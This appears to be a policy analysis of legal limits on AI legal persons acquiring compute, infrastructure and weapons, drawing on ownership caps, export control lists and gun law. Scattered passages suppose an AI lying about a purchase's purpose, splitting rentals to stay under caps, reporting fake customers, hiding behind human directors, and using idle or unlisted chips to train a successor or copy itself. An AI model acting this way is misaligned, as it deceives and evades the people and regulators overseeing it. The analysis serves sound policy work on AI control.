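For almost eighty years, the FCC treated 25% as the practical limit for broadcasters, although the statute let it approve more. It approved higher foreign stakes far more readily for telephone companies and other carriers, which don't control what their customers transmit. The broadcasters' trade association counted about 150 such approvals for carriers by the 2013 ruling. The FCC made a few exceptions for broadcasters, and the best known was for Rupert Murdoch's Fox stations. In 1995, it found that Murdoch's Australian company, News Corporation, had supplied nearly all the capital of the stations' parent company but held only 24% of the votes, and it let the arrangement continue.

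The change began when broadcasters asked for access to foreign money, arguing that they had to compete for investment with Netflix, Google and other companies not subject to the cap. In 2013, the FCC agreed to consider larger stakes case by case. In 2016, it replaced this with a standard procedure for requesting up to 100% foreign ownership of a broadcaster's parent. In February 2017, it let two Australian citizens take full control of four radio stations in Alaska and Texas, the first such grant apart from one-off waivers, according to Next TV's *FCC Grants First 100% Foreign Control of U.S. Broadcasters*.

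Permission to exceed the cap now seems fairly ordinary. *FCC Gives Connoisseur the Green Light On Foreign Stake* (Coats, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the FCC allowed up to 100% foreign ownership of the radio company Connoisseur, which had two deals pending that would have taken it past the cap. A month later, FCC staff gave Paramount the same ceiling without a vote of the commissioners. After such a ruling, the FCC mainly checks new foreign investors who want more than 5% or 10%. This is similar to what CFIUS does, the federal committee that reviews foreign acquisitions for security risks.

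All of this happened without Congress changing the 25% clause. The 20% limit on direct stakes gives the FCC no similar discretion over broadcasters, and it still applies in full. But it may have survived partly because foreign investors can easily avoid it by putting an American parent company between themselves and the licence. In its rules, the FCC tells anyone who wants control to do this.

The reactor ban had no waiver, so loosening it took an act of Congress. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which was meant to speed up reactor construction, made an exception for owners from India and most OECD members. The NRC must first find that the licence would not harm national defence or public health and safety. EDF could now apply to own a reactor outright. The ban itself remains in law, and the exception is separate from it. The U.S. Code's *Commercial licenses* lists only one amendment to section 103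 from the 2024 act, a technical correction. The NRC's regulation still stated the ban without the exception more than a year later.

The airline cap has changed least. Since 1991, the Department of Transportation has let some foreign investors hold up to 49% of an airline's equity if they hold no more than 25% of the votes. The Department of Transportation (2006) proposed a narrower reading of "actual control", which would have let foreigners take part in commercial decisions while citizens controlled matters such as safety and security. Members of Congress objected, and the department withdrew the plan in December 2006. The Department of Transportation (2007) restated the full test in April 2007, and the statutory definition was still the same in April 2026.

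Three statutes are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that a cap lasts longer when the agency in charge cannot waive it. Companies that want foreign money can lobby an agency for years, and chip sellers would have the same reason to lobby for waivers for AI buyers. But a ban without a waiver is hard to correct if it proves mistaken. Congress, for example, took seventy years to let companies from friendly countries own American reactors.

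The texts of these statutes are much better evidence that legislators can define ownership and control well enough for an agency to apply them than that the caps worked. The wording cannot show whether a cap kept propaganda off the air or made a reactor safer. Finding out would require comparing stations or reactors with and without foreign owners, and for most of the period the caps left few foreign owners to study. The loosening of the caps does not prove that they failed, since the original danger may have shrunk.

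### Licences, proof of status and renting

A licence requirement lets the government block a purchase before it happens. A broadcaster that wants to exceed the cap must submit a diagram of its owners and certify that its figures are right. It must report later changes within 30 days, and it can lose its licence if it lies. Nobody needs a licence to own a warehouse full of AI chips, so an AI legal person could buy them without any official hearing about it. A cap on compute would therefore need a new permit, perhaps for data centres above a certain size. Much critical infrastructure already needs some kind of licence, so an ownership rule would be easier to add there.

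The caps also depend on knowing who is foreign. The FCC struggles to trace owners through layers of investment funds, even though people have passports and companies have a place of incorporation. In 2016 it decided that shareholder surveys were impractical for public companies, which may rely on what they know or reasonably should know. Since May 2026, private companies too can avoid punishment for exceeding the limit if the change was beyond their control and they could not reasonably have foreseen it.

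Proving that an AI runs a company would be harder than proving that foreigners own it. A register would identify the AI legal persons that the law had created openly, and a cap could apply to them without much difficulty. But an ordinary company can hand its decisions to software overnight without selling a share or replacing a director, whereas its nationality rarely changes so quietly. The agency would have to rely on sworn statements about who makes the decisions, backed by inspections, and a human director who signs everything the software proposes could make a false statement look true.

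An advantage of licensing is that it can cover renting as well as ownership. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC licenses people to "acquire, possess, use" a reactor, so leasing one would not avoid the Act's ban on foreign ownership. The FCC applies its foreign-ownership rules to carriers and to some companies that lease radio frequencies from them, though a foreigner who only makes a phone call needs no approval.

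A permit system for compute could similarly require approval for an AI legal person that rents ten thousand chips for six months, but not for one that pays for a few hours of ordinary computing. This would do more to prevent self-improvement than a cap on owning chips, because it would cover rentals large enough to train a successor. The AI might still split a large job among many small rentals, so the permit rules would need to add up its computing time across rentals, as the FCC adds up ownership stakes.

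## Control lists and the problem of defining the banned assets

An asset-class ban, whether it works through permits or outright prohibition, needs a list that sellers can use to work out what is forbidden. The most developed models are the *control lists* in export law. These are official lists of goods and technologies, defined by technical parameters, whose export needs a licence.

### How governments build control lists

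The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries founded in 1996, keeps one list of munitions and another of *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members decide by consensus, and the lists have legal force in a country only once that country writes them into its own law. In the United States, the State Department runs the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Commerce Control List.

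The Commerce list follows Wassenaar closely but slowly. The descriptions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 774*, which covers especially sensitive items, come directly from Wassenaar's. The bureau's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) revised 22 entries to match decisions members had made more than a year earlier. The United States acted alone in adopting its limits on AI chips. Russia, as a Wassenaar member, could block any attempt to add them to that list.

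Most entries describe an item by what it can measurably do. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* includes a pulse generator if it puts more than 6 volts into a load of under 55 ohms and switches in less than 500 trillionths of a second. A rifle magazine that holds 17 to 50 rounds has its own paragraph. A smaller one counts as a generic part, and a larger one belongs on the Munitions List. A seller can apply these rules without knowing the buyer's intentions. Unlisted items are classed as EAR99, and most exports of them need no licence.

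An exporter must check the lists in a fixed order, starting with the Munitions List. If that list covers the item, even in a broad catch-all paragraph, the exporter stops there. Otherwise the exporter checks the Commerce entries for less sensitive military goods, then the entries for parts "specially designed" for those goods, and only then the ordinary dual-use entries. A computer specially designed for military use therefore counts as military electronics, however slow it is. A ban on AI purchases could use the same order, so that an armed drone with a powerful chip would fall under the rules for weapons rather than the looser ones for compute.

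Some rules depend on what the buyer will do with an item. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* reproduces a list of goods that need a licence if they are going to certain military users, including depleted uranium shielding for X-ray equipment in shipments of more than 1,000 kilograms. A similar rule might forbid AI legal persons from buying anything for training a successor. This would cover goods that nobody had thought to list, but the seller would have to know the purpose of the purchase, and the AI system could lie about it.

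The Commerce list also has a temporary section for new items that fit no existing entry. In January 2020 the bureau added software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images and similar data. Items drop out on a fixed date unless the bureau renews them, and the bureau kept this software there for three years. A ban would probably need a similar section, since AI systems may develop technologies that no existing entry describes.

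### How the United States defines an AI chip

Entry 3A090 of the Commerce list covers AI chips. Its main measure is *total processing performance*, or TPP, which is the most operations the chip could theoretically perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Speed-ups from skipping zeros don't count, and if the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result applies.

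Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. At 8 bits it is twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much, so the result is the same. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, can perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 2,370.

The entry also uses *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could sell several small chips that each fell below the limit but together matched a large one. The main thresholds date from October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect in November 2026, and its summary lists no change to them.

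| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| **Upper** | 4,800 or more | Any |
| **Upper** | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| **Lower** | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| **Lower** | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The H100 has more than three times the TPP needed for the upper tier. The H20 falls about 30 points below the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 is also below the 3.2 limit.

A measure of computing power has to suit the danger it is meant to track. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced an older formula for rating supercomputers after a Wassenaar decision. The new formula counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which suited the physics simulations that worried governments then, but it would give a low score to a chip built for 8-bit or 16-bit AI work.

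The level of the threshold matters as much as the formula. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes a lower tier of chip controls, since revised, that began at 8 trillion operations a second. Apple's newest phone chip at the time could perform 17 trillion. Those controls were light, so covering a phone chip did little harm, but the same threshold in an asset-class ban would stop an AI legal person from owning a phone.

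### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The original rule of October 2022 listed a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. Nvidia responded by making versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links for China.

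| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A100** | 4,990 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| **A800** | 4,990 | 400 | No | Yes |
| **H100** | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| **H800** | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| **H20** | 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

The slower links turned out to matter little. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that the bureau tightened the rule in 2023 because it had learned that some unlisted chips were nearly as good for training as the listed ones. The bureau dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density.

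Nvidia then designed the H20, which does far fewer calculations per second than the H100 but keeps its fast links. The H20's memory is also faster, moving about 4 terabytes a second against the H100's 3.35. Memory speed often limits how fast a finished model runs, so the H20 can beat the H100 at some of that work. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and link speeds. That summer the government agreed to allow sales again.

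Nvidia was following the rules as written. Manufacturers can design products around any published threshold, and they would have the same incentive to do so if AI legal persons became rich customers. Regulators can lower the limit, but advance notice lets customers buy before the change takes effect. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security defended giving so little warning of its 2022 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. An AI system could place its orders within minutes of an announcement.

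Some chip designers may lie about how fast their chips are. A foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design, often can't tell from the design file how fast the finished chip will be, and its contract may forbid it to look. The bureau had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with fast memory and more than 50 billion transistors. But it found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limit, and that a customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion and have another company package it into something more powerful.

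Since January 2025 the bureau has presumed that certain advanced chips belong in the upper tier unless the foundry or packaging company shows otherwise in one of a few approved ways. The rule relies on facts that are easier to check, such as the manufacturing process and the transistor count. This seems the better model for a ban on AI purchases, because a seller's honest mistake about a chip's speed could otherwise defeat the ban. But presumptions also catch harmless chips. Companies that commented on the 2022 rule complained that its complexity would lead smaller firms to refuse legitimate sales to be safe.

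### Where the chip rules stand in late 2026

A listed chip needs a licence for certain destinations but is not banned, and a separate policy governs how officials decide on licences. In January 2026 the bureau changed that policy for some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie says the conditions include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an independent American laboratory and know-your-customer checks, in which the seller establishes who the buyer is. According to Compute Law Blog, the chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, although its TPP is more than six times that of the H20, whose export to China the government had stopped nine months earlier.

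The November 2026 rule extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and to some data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rescission removed the entry for AI model weights. For a time, the Commerce list had included trained models as well as the chips used to train them, though the government never enforced the rule.

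Export rules also restrict who can buy. Since November 2023, a licence requirement has applied to companies headquartered in certain countries, or with a parent there, even when the company is located elsewhere (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). An asset-class ban would similarly need to cover both AI legal persons and the companies they control. If the ban left officials no discretion, sellers and buyers would have more reason to dispute whether a chip was on the list, because officials could never license the sale of a listed chip.

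### Can a list separate AI chips from ordinary computers?

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues, contrary to some critics, that controlling AI chips doesn't require policing ordinary computers. It defends Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to track AI chips and regulate AI together. It notes that an H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so a cheaper computer doesn't contain one. Combining many small chips works badly because they have too little memory and exchange data too slowly. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it also used AI chips.

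Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many for anyone to assemble in secret. The estimate could become less reassuring if production of consumer hardware roughly doubled, which Astral Codex Ten expects in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. Plan A proposes capping production or redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI.

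This is persuasive about training a leading model from scratch, but price doesn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that launched at $1,599, has a TPP of about 5,280, which is a third of the H100's and above the limit of 4,800. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* mentions that the 2023 rule exempted chips for consumer use. But the exemption applies only below 4,800, so Nvidia made a slower version for China, the 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

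The exemption also depends on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centres, which is a poor guide to how a buyer will use it. Workshops in China have rebuilt 4090s with twice the memory for use in servers. Scattered gaming cards are much better at running many copies of a small model than at training a large one, because the copies don't need to exchange data. An AI system small enough to fit on such cards could therefore run more copies of itself without acquiring any listed chip.

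Limiting the total computing power an AI legal person owns would make more sense than banning particular chips. Regulators already use such totals. A rule reproduced by CustomsMobile requires export licence applicants to state the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips they want to export. The November 2026 rule on data centres applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, counted across sites that work as one. That is about 760 H100s, or would be about 2,550 of the slower gaming cards if the rule counted unlisted chips.

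### The chips an AI system runs on

A limit on total computing power could let an AI legal person own the chips it runs on, if running a model takes much less computing power than training one. DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough idea of the gap. It fits in the memory of eight H200 chips, which have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 127,000. DeepSeek reported that training it took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP per chip, so eight of them would need about 40 years to repeat the training.

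A limit of 12 million would be much too high for this purpose, since 760 chips could do the same training in about five months. A limit of 200,000 would allow one copy of the model to run, with some capacity left over, while keeping the training time at around 25 years. These figures assume that the hardware is equally efficient at every scale, and better training methods would shorten the times. They also leave out kinds of self-improvement that need less compute, such as adjusting an existing model.

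A successful AI business would have more trouble staying under the limit. A system with a million customers might need thousands of chips to answer them, and those chips could train a successor when demand was low, such as at night. Regulators could require such a business to rent any capacity above the limit from an operator that checks what the chips are doing. They could instead set a larger limit for businesses with many customers, but then the AI system would have a reason to report customers it didn't have.

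### Defining critical infrastructure

The best-known American list of critical infrastructure is far too broad for a ban. A 2013 presidential directive named 16 sectors, and a 2024 memorandum kept them. They include energy, water and communications. They also include food and agriculture, and "commercial facilities", which covers hotels, casinos and shops, so an AI legal person barred from all 16 could not run a shop.

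The regulations for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign acquisitions, contain a narrower list. Vorys' *Appendix A to CFIUS Regulations* reproduces it as a table that pairs assets with functions. The first row covers companies that own or operate an internet network able to reach every other network without paying for the connection. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Long-Awaited Proposed CFIUS Regulations* explains that the list covers a company only if it performs the function listed for that asset.

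Many rows set a minimum size, such as a refinery that can produce at least 300,000 barrels a day. The functions also differ from row to row. The table covers companies that own or operate the high-voltage power system, and companies that manufacture or service the industrial control systems that run it. A ban built on these pairs of assets and functions could stop an AI legal person from servicing a power station's controls while letting it own an office building next door.

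The table would still need revision. *Simplified Critical Infrastructure Matrix* (2020), by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, calls it a "frustrating maze" of references to other laws. The table also reflects worries about foreign governments, so it emphasises military bases and mostly leaves out the local wires that carry electricity to homes, even though someone who controlled those wires could black out a city. It includes a data centre only if the centre is where an undersea cable comes ashore, so a ban would have to cover most data centres as compute rather than as critical infrastructure.

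A data centre's power contract falls outside the table, because buying electricity does not make a customer an owner or operator of the grid. That is sensible for ordinary contracts, but a ban should cover contracts that let the buyer decide when a power station runs, because they give the buyer effective control of it. A very large customer can also disturb the grid by disconnecting. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand in northern Virginia disconnected at once after a fault on a power line, and grid operators had to act to keep the voltage down. A limit on how quickly a data centre may change its demand would address this better than a ban on buying power, and it could apply to human owners too.

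Shares raise a different problem, because an AI legal person that owns 1% of Nvidia has no claim on any of Nvidia's chips. If the ban covered every share in a chip maker, power company or arms manufacturer, AI legal persons could not buy an ordinary index fund, and they would have less to lose from a war that destroyed those companies. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Final CFIUS Regulations Are Effective Today* describes a test based on the investor's role. The test covers involvement, other than by voting shares, in important decisions about critical technologies or the operation and supply of infrastructure. A ban could combine this test with a cap on votes like the one for broadcasters. An AI legal person could then hold a small stake in Nvidia but not help decide which customers get its chips.

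### Defining weapons

The Munitions List covers tanks, missiles and warships, and adapting those entries would be fairly easy. But the Commerce list also includes some weapons, such as semi-automatic rifles, because only fully automatic rifles are on the Munitions List. A ban that copied the Munitions List alone would not stop an AI legal person from buying semi-automatic rifles.

Control lists based on technical thresholds can leave out dangerous drones. The Commerce entry for non-military drones covers models that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least half an hour if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46 kilometres an hour. Many of the small drones that carry explosives in Ukraine fly for less than half an hour. Lowering the time limit would also cover the drones that farmers and photographers use. A cap on how many drones an AI legal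 person can acquire may work better, since ten thousand camera drones could be a threat even though a single one poses little danger.

The Commerce list names pathogens, such as Ebola virus, and also covers some of their genetic material. Names are clear, but a newly designed organism doesn't have one. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that DNA suppliers' screening software missed many of them. A patch improved the software, but it still missed some. Barring AI legal persons from ordering any custom DNA without a human laboratory's approval would be safer than using a list of names, but it would slow legitimate medical research.

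Offensive software is the hardest to define. In 2013, Wassenaar members agreed to control tools that create, deliver or direct intrusion software, which breaks into computers. They left out the intrusion software itself, largely because security researchers need to exchange samples of it. Researchers still objected that the first draft of the American rule, in 2015, would block ordinary defensive work, and the United States did not adopt a final version until 2021.

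A ban on acquiring hacking software would do little, because a capable AI system can write its own. The same model can find software flaws to fix them or to exploit them, so a performance threshold for hacking ability would cover many systems that do useful security work. Existing laws against unauthorised access to other people's computers avoid this problem of definition.

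## Studies of United States law on who may not buy a gun

A control list defines which goods a ban covers, but the ban also needs a way to keep those goods from barred buyers. American gun law is the best-studied attempt to do this. Most adults in the United States may buy a gun, but *prohibited persons* may not, because federal law bars them from possessing one based on a status such as a felony conviction. Like a ban on AI purchases, the law bars a class of persons from acquiring a class of goods, and researchers have decades of data on how people evade it.

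### How the ban works

The ban is in section 922 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Subsection (g) makes it a crime for nine groups to possess or receive a gun:

- people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of drugs
- people whom a court has committed to a mental institution or judged mentally unfit
- foreigners who are in the country unlawfully or on most temporary visas
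- people with a dishonourable discharge from the military
- people who have renounced US citizenship
- people under certain restraining orders for domestic violence
- people convicted of a domestic-violence misdemeanour

Because the subsection forbids possession, it covers borrowing and renting as well as buying, so a felon who rents a pistol at a shooting range breaks the law. But a felon can sometimes legally own a gun that someone else controls. In *Henderson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a felon who had surrendered his guns could still have them sold or given to someone else, provided he kept no control over them. A compute ban that forbade possession, with an exception for small amounts, would cover an AI legal person that logs into rented chips and controls what they run.

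Subsection (d) bars dealers and private owners alike from selling a gun to anyone they know or have "reasonable cause to believe" is prohibited. Licensed dealers must also check whether the buyer is prohibited. The buyer shows photo identification and fills in federal Form 4473. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2022), the buyer attests on the form that they are the actual buyer and not a prohibited person.

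The dealer then contacts the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), either through the FBI, which runs it, or through a state agency. The check searches criminal histories, warrants and protection orders, and an index of people barred for other reasons. That index held 25.4 million records at the end of 2021 (Davis, Karberg and colleagues, 2025, *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021*). The dealer learns whether the sale may proceed or the check needs more time. If three business days pass without an answer, the dealer may hand over the gun unless state law forbids it.

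Webster and Wintemute (2015), in *Effects of Policies Designed to Keep Firearms from High-Risk Individuals*, explain that federal law prohibits a central registry of gun buyers and requires the FBI to destroy information from its background checks within 24 hours. Officials therefore cannot look up how many guns someone has. This matters less for a rule that bars some people from having guns and sets no limit for everyone else. A cap on the total compute an AI legal person may hold would require the kind of register that gun law prohibits.

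### Buying through someone else

The obvious way around a background check is a *straw purchase*, in which an eligible buyer secretly buys the gun for someone else. Section 922(a)(6) makes it a crime to deceive a dealer about any fact "material to the lawfulness of the sale". Courts disagreed for years about whether this covered straw purchases for people who could have bought the gun legally themselves.

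In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that falsely claiming to be the actual buyer of a gun is a crime even if the real buyer may legally own one. Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, bought a handgun for his uncle because he thought he could get a police discount. The uncle had sent him a cheque, was eligible to own a gun, and later passed his own background check. But Abramski had stated on the form that he was the actual buyer, and the Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that identity and background checks would be useless if dealers could run them on a stand-in while the gun went to someone else. The dissenters thought the lie did not affect whether the sale was lawful, because the uncle was eligible.

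The ruling does not bar gifts. Someone who buys a gun with their own money and gives it to a relative is the actual buyer, and the gift is legal under federal law if both live in the same state and the giver has no reason to think the relative is prohibited from having a gun.

Until 2022, prosecutors mostly had to charge straw purchases as paperwork offences. Congress then made straw purchasing itself a crime under section 932 and firearms trafficking a crime under section 933.

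| Offence | Who commits it | Must the real recipient be a prohibited person? | Longest ordinary sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **922(a)(6)** | A buyer who deceives a dealer | No | 10 years |
| **922(d)** | A seller who ignores the signs | Yes, or be planning certain crimes or resales | 15 years |
| **922(g)** | The prohibited person who has the gun | Yes | 15 years |
| **932** | The stand-in | Yes, or be planning certain crimes or resales | 15 years, or 25 if the stand-in has reason to expect a serious crime |
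| **933** | Anyone who passes on or receives the gun | Their possession must be a felony | 15 years |

Dealers must also report anyone who buys two or more handguns from them in any period of five business days. A trafficker who wants ten pistols can avoid triggering a report by sending ten people to buy one each instead of sending one person to buy all ten.

### How the law would treat an AI buyer now

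The firearms chapter of the U.S. Code defines a person to include "any individual, corporation, company, association, firm, partnership, society, or joint stock company". A company with a felony conviction can therefore be banned from buying guns, though convictions for antitrust and similar business offences don't count. In the 1960s the parent company of the gunmaker Winchester pleaded guilty to felonies over a kickback scheme, and in 1965 Congress changed the law so that officials could lift the ban for offenders like it.

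No category of prohibited buyer covers AI systems. An AI-run company with a clean record could buy a rifle today by sending a human officer to the shop. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) requires the officer to fill in the form with their own details and attach a sworn statement that the gun will belong to the company. The background check would cover the officer, not the software that ordered the purchase.

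An AI system that was a legal person in its own right, with no company around it, would probably be unable to buy a gun from a licensed dealer, because the dealer must see identification with the buyer's photograph. A private seller doesn't have to ask for identification. Federal law also requires no background check for a sale between two unlicensed people in the same state, although several states require one, as the Congressional Research Service notes. It is unclear whether federal law would stop an AI legal person from buying a gun this way.

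Congress could close the gap by adding AI legal persons to the lists in subsections (d) and (g). The straw-purchase crime in section 932 would then also cover buying a gun for one, because it refers to the list in subsection (d).

The Second Amendment limits whom the government may bar from having guns. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld the ban on gun possession by people under certain restraining orders, relying on a judge's finding that the individual posed a credible threat. A ban on all AI legal persons would apply without such a finding. But to challenge it, an AI system would first have to show that it belongs to "the people" whose right the amendment protects. A human owner could bring a challenge more easily, as with Montana's Right to Compute Act.

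US gun law has already dealt with buyers that are legal entities rather than people. Machine guns, silencers and some other weapons need individual federal approval. Individuals had to submit fingerprints and photographs to get it, but trusts and companies did not. The ATF counted about 840 applications from such entities in 2000 and 40,700 in 2012. Some of that growth must reflect silencers becoming more popular, but gun owners also openly recommended trusts as a way to avoid fingerprinting. Since 2016, the ATF has required fingerprints, photographs and a background check for each "responsible person", meaning any individual who can direct how the entity handles its weapons.

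This is a good model for an AI-run company because it covers the decision-makers behind an entity. But the rule counts only individuals as responsible persons, so a company whose software made every decision would list the humans who sign its papers, and they would pass.

### What happens at the counter

Davis and colleagues count 22.4 million applications to buy guns or obtain gun permits in 2021. Authorities denied 371,000 of them, or 1.7%. They have denied about 4.8 million applications since 1994, when the Brady Act first required checks nationwide.

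More recent counts cover only the number of checks. Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* (2026) reports 25.05 million checks in 2025. Many of these were not for sales, since states also use the system to issue and recheck permits. The gun industry's trade association, NSSF (2026), counted 14.6 million related to sales.

The denial rate is a poor measure of whether the ban works. It would be low if prohibited persons stayed away from dealers, but also if the records were too poor to identify them. The rate fell from 2.4% in 1999 to 1.6% in 2003, which the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2004) attributed to would-be buyers becoming more reluctant to undergo checks. That is plausible, because the share of applications denied for felony reasons fell by more than half between 1999 and 2021. But people who stop going to dealers may buy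 guns elsewhere.

The check also stops some people who may legally buy a gun. The FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024) shows that 22,615 people challenged a denial in 2023. By the end of the year, the FBI had reversed 6,263 denials, a third of the challenges it had resolved. The most common reason was that fingerprints showed the buyer was not the person in the record. Names and birth dates evidently do not identify people reliably, and an AI system has no fingerprints or face to check instead.

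Slow records can also let prohibited people get guns. In the same year, the FBI notified the ATF of 3,139 cases in which a dealer might already have handed a gun to a prohibited person because the three days allowed for a check had run out. A compute ban could easily avoid this by blocking each sale until the check is finished. Large orders for AI chips often take months to fill, so a longer check would add little delay.

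Few people go to federal prison for trying and failing to buy a gun. The FBI denied 116,587 purchases in 2023, and the ATF sent a small fraction of those denials to its field offices. Its count of 9,009 referrals includes some from states that run their own checks. By the end of the year, those referrals had led to 14 indictments and five convictions. Some cases were still open, and states also bring prosecutions, but this is roughly one federal indictment for every 8,000 denials. By contrast, TRAC, which compiles federal court records, lists 600 prosecutions under section 922 in March 2026 alone. Most people prosecuted under that section are felons whom police caught with a gun.

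### Where prisoners got their guns

In 2016, the Bureau of Justice Statistics interviewed 24,848 people in state and federal prisons. About a fifth had carried a gun during the crime they were imprisoned for. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019) reports where those guns came from.

| Source | Share of armed prisoners |
|---|---|
| **Street or underground market** | 43% |
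| **Family, friends and other individuals** | 25% |
| **Shop, pawnshop, flea market or gun show** | 10% |
| **Theft** | 6% |
| **Other, including guns found at the scene** | 17% |

Only 7% of the prisoners had bought the gun from a licensed dealer under their own name. Almost all of the rest had obtained it without passing a check themselves. But the survey covers only the last time the gun changed hands, and most guns sold on the street were first sold legally. It also covers only people who got a gun and went to prison, so it leaves out anyone the ban kept from getting one. Many of these prisoners also weren't prohibited from having a gun when they committed the crime. Webster and Wintemute note that in 13 states with rules no stricter than the federal ones, only 40% of people imprisoned for gun crimes had been barred from having the gun they used.

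Earlier rounds of the survey suggest that buyers moved from shops and gun shows to family and friends. Between 1991 and 1997, a period that includes the start of the Brady Act, the share of armed prisoners who got their gun from a shop or gun show fell from 21% to 14%, while the share who got it from family or friends rose from 34% to 40%. The drug trade and policing also changed in those years, so the Act's background checks may not explain all of the shift.

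Switching to illegal sellers takes time and money. *Underground Gun Markets* (2007), a study of illegal gun sales in Chicago by Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, found high prices, long searches and many failed deals. A teenager with $100 might give up, whereas a profitable AI legal person could pay more, although paying more wouldn't remove the risk that the seller was an undercover agent.

### Dealers who will sell to a stand-in

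In *Buying a handgun for someone else* (2003), Sorenson and Vittes had callers telephone 120 dealers in large cities and ask about buying a handgun, sometimes for a girlfriend or boyfriend. Just over half were willing to sell regardless of who the gun was for. Wintemute ran a stricter test in California for a 2010 paper. The callers said their partner "needs" a gun, which suggests a straw purchase rather than a gift, and 30 of the 149 retailers who answered agreed to the sale.

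A dealer who says yes on the phone might still refuse in the shop, and some may have thought the caller was describing a legal gift. Even so, a fifth is a high share of dealers to agree to a sale that could lose them their licence. The callers also all but said they were buying for someone else. A careful stand-in wouldn't mention it, and an honest dealer would then have little reason to refuse.

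Webster and Wintemute cite tracing data in which 1% of dealers had sold more than half of the guns that police recovered and traced. Some of those dealers may just sell a lot of guns, but the finding suggests that watching sellers can achieve more than watching buyers. This favours a ban on AI legal persons acquiring compute, because a handful of companies design nearly all the advanced AI chips, while the United States has tens of thousands of gun dealers.

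### Do refused buyers commit fewer crimes?

The best evidence on the ban itself comes from California studies that followed individuals. *Effectiveness of denial of handgun purchase* (Wright, Wintemute and Rivara, 1999) compared 170 felons whose handgun purchase the state had denied with 2,470 buyers who had a felony arrest but no felony conviction. After adjustment for age, sex, race and criminal history, the buyers were 21% more likely than the felons to be arrested later for a gun crime and 24% more likely to be arrested for a violent crime.

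The convicted felons did better even though they would normally be the riskier group. But the researchers could not fully adjust for differences between the two groups. Webster and Wintemute add that a felon who tries to buy from a licensed dealer may have few criminal contacts and be less dangerous than most felons. The result might not hold for someone who knows where to buy a gun on the street.

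A better comparison became possible in 1991, when California began to bar people convicted of violent misdemeanours from buying guns. Wintemute's *Effectiveness of Denial of Handgun Purchase by Violent Misdemeanants* compared 986 people denied under the new rule with 787 who had the same kind of conviction but had bought handguns in 1989 or 1990. All were under 35. Over three years, the earlier buyers were 29% more likely to be arrested for a gun or violent crime, with a margin of error from 4% to 60%. The groups did not differ in arrests for other crimes, as one would expect if the gun, rather than a general tendency to break the law, made the difference.

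This is probably the strongest sign that refusing a sale can affect later crime, even in a country where guns are common. But the groups applied at different times and were not randomly assigned, and arrests are an imperfect measure of crime.

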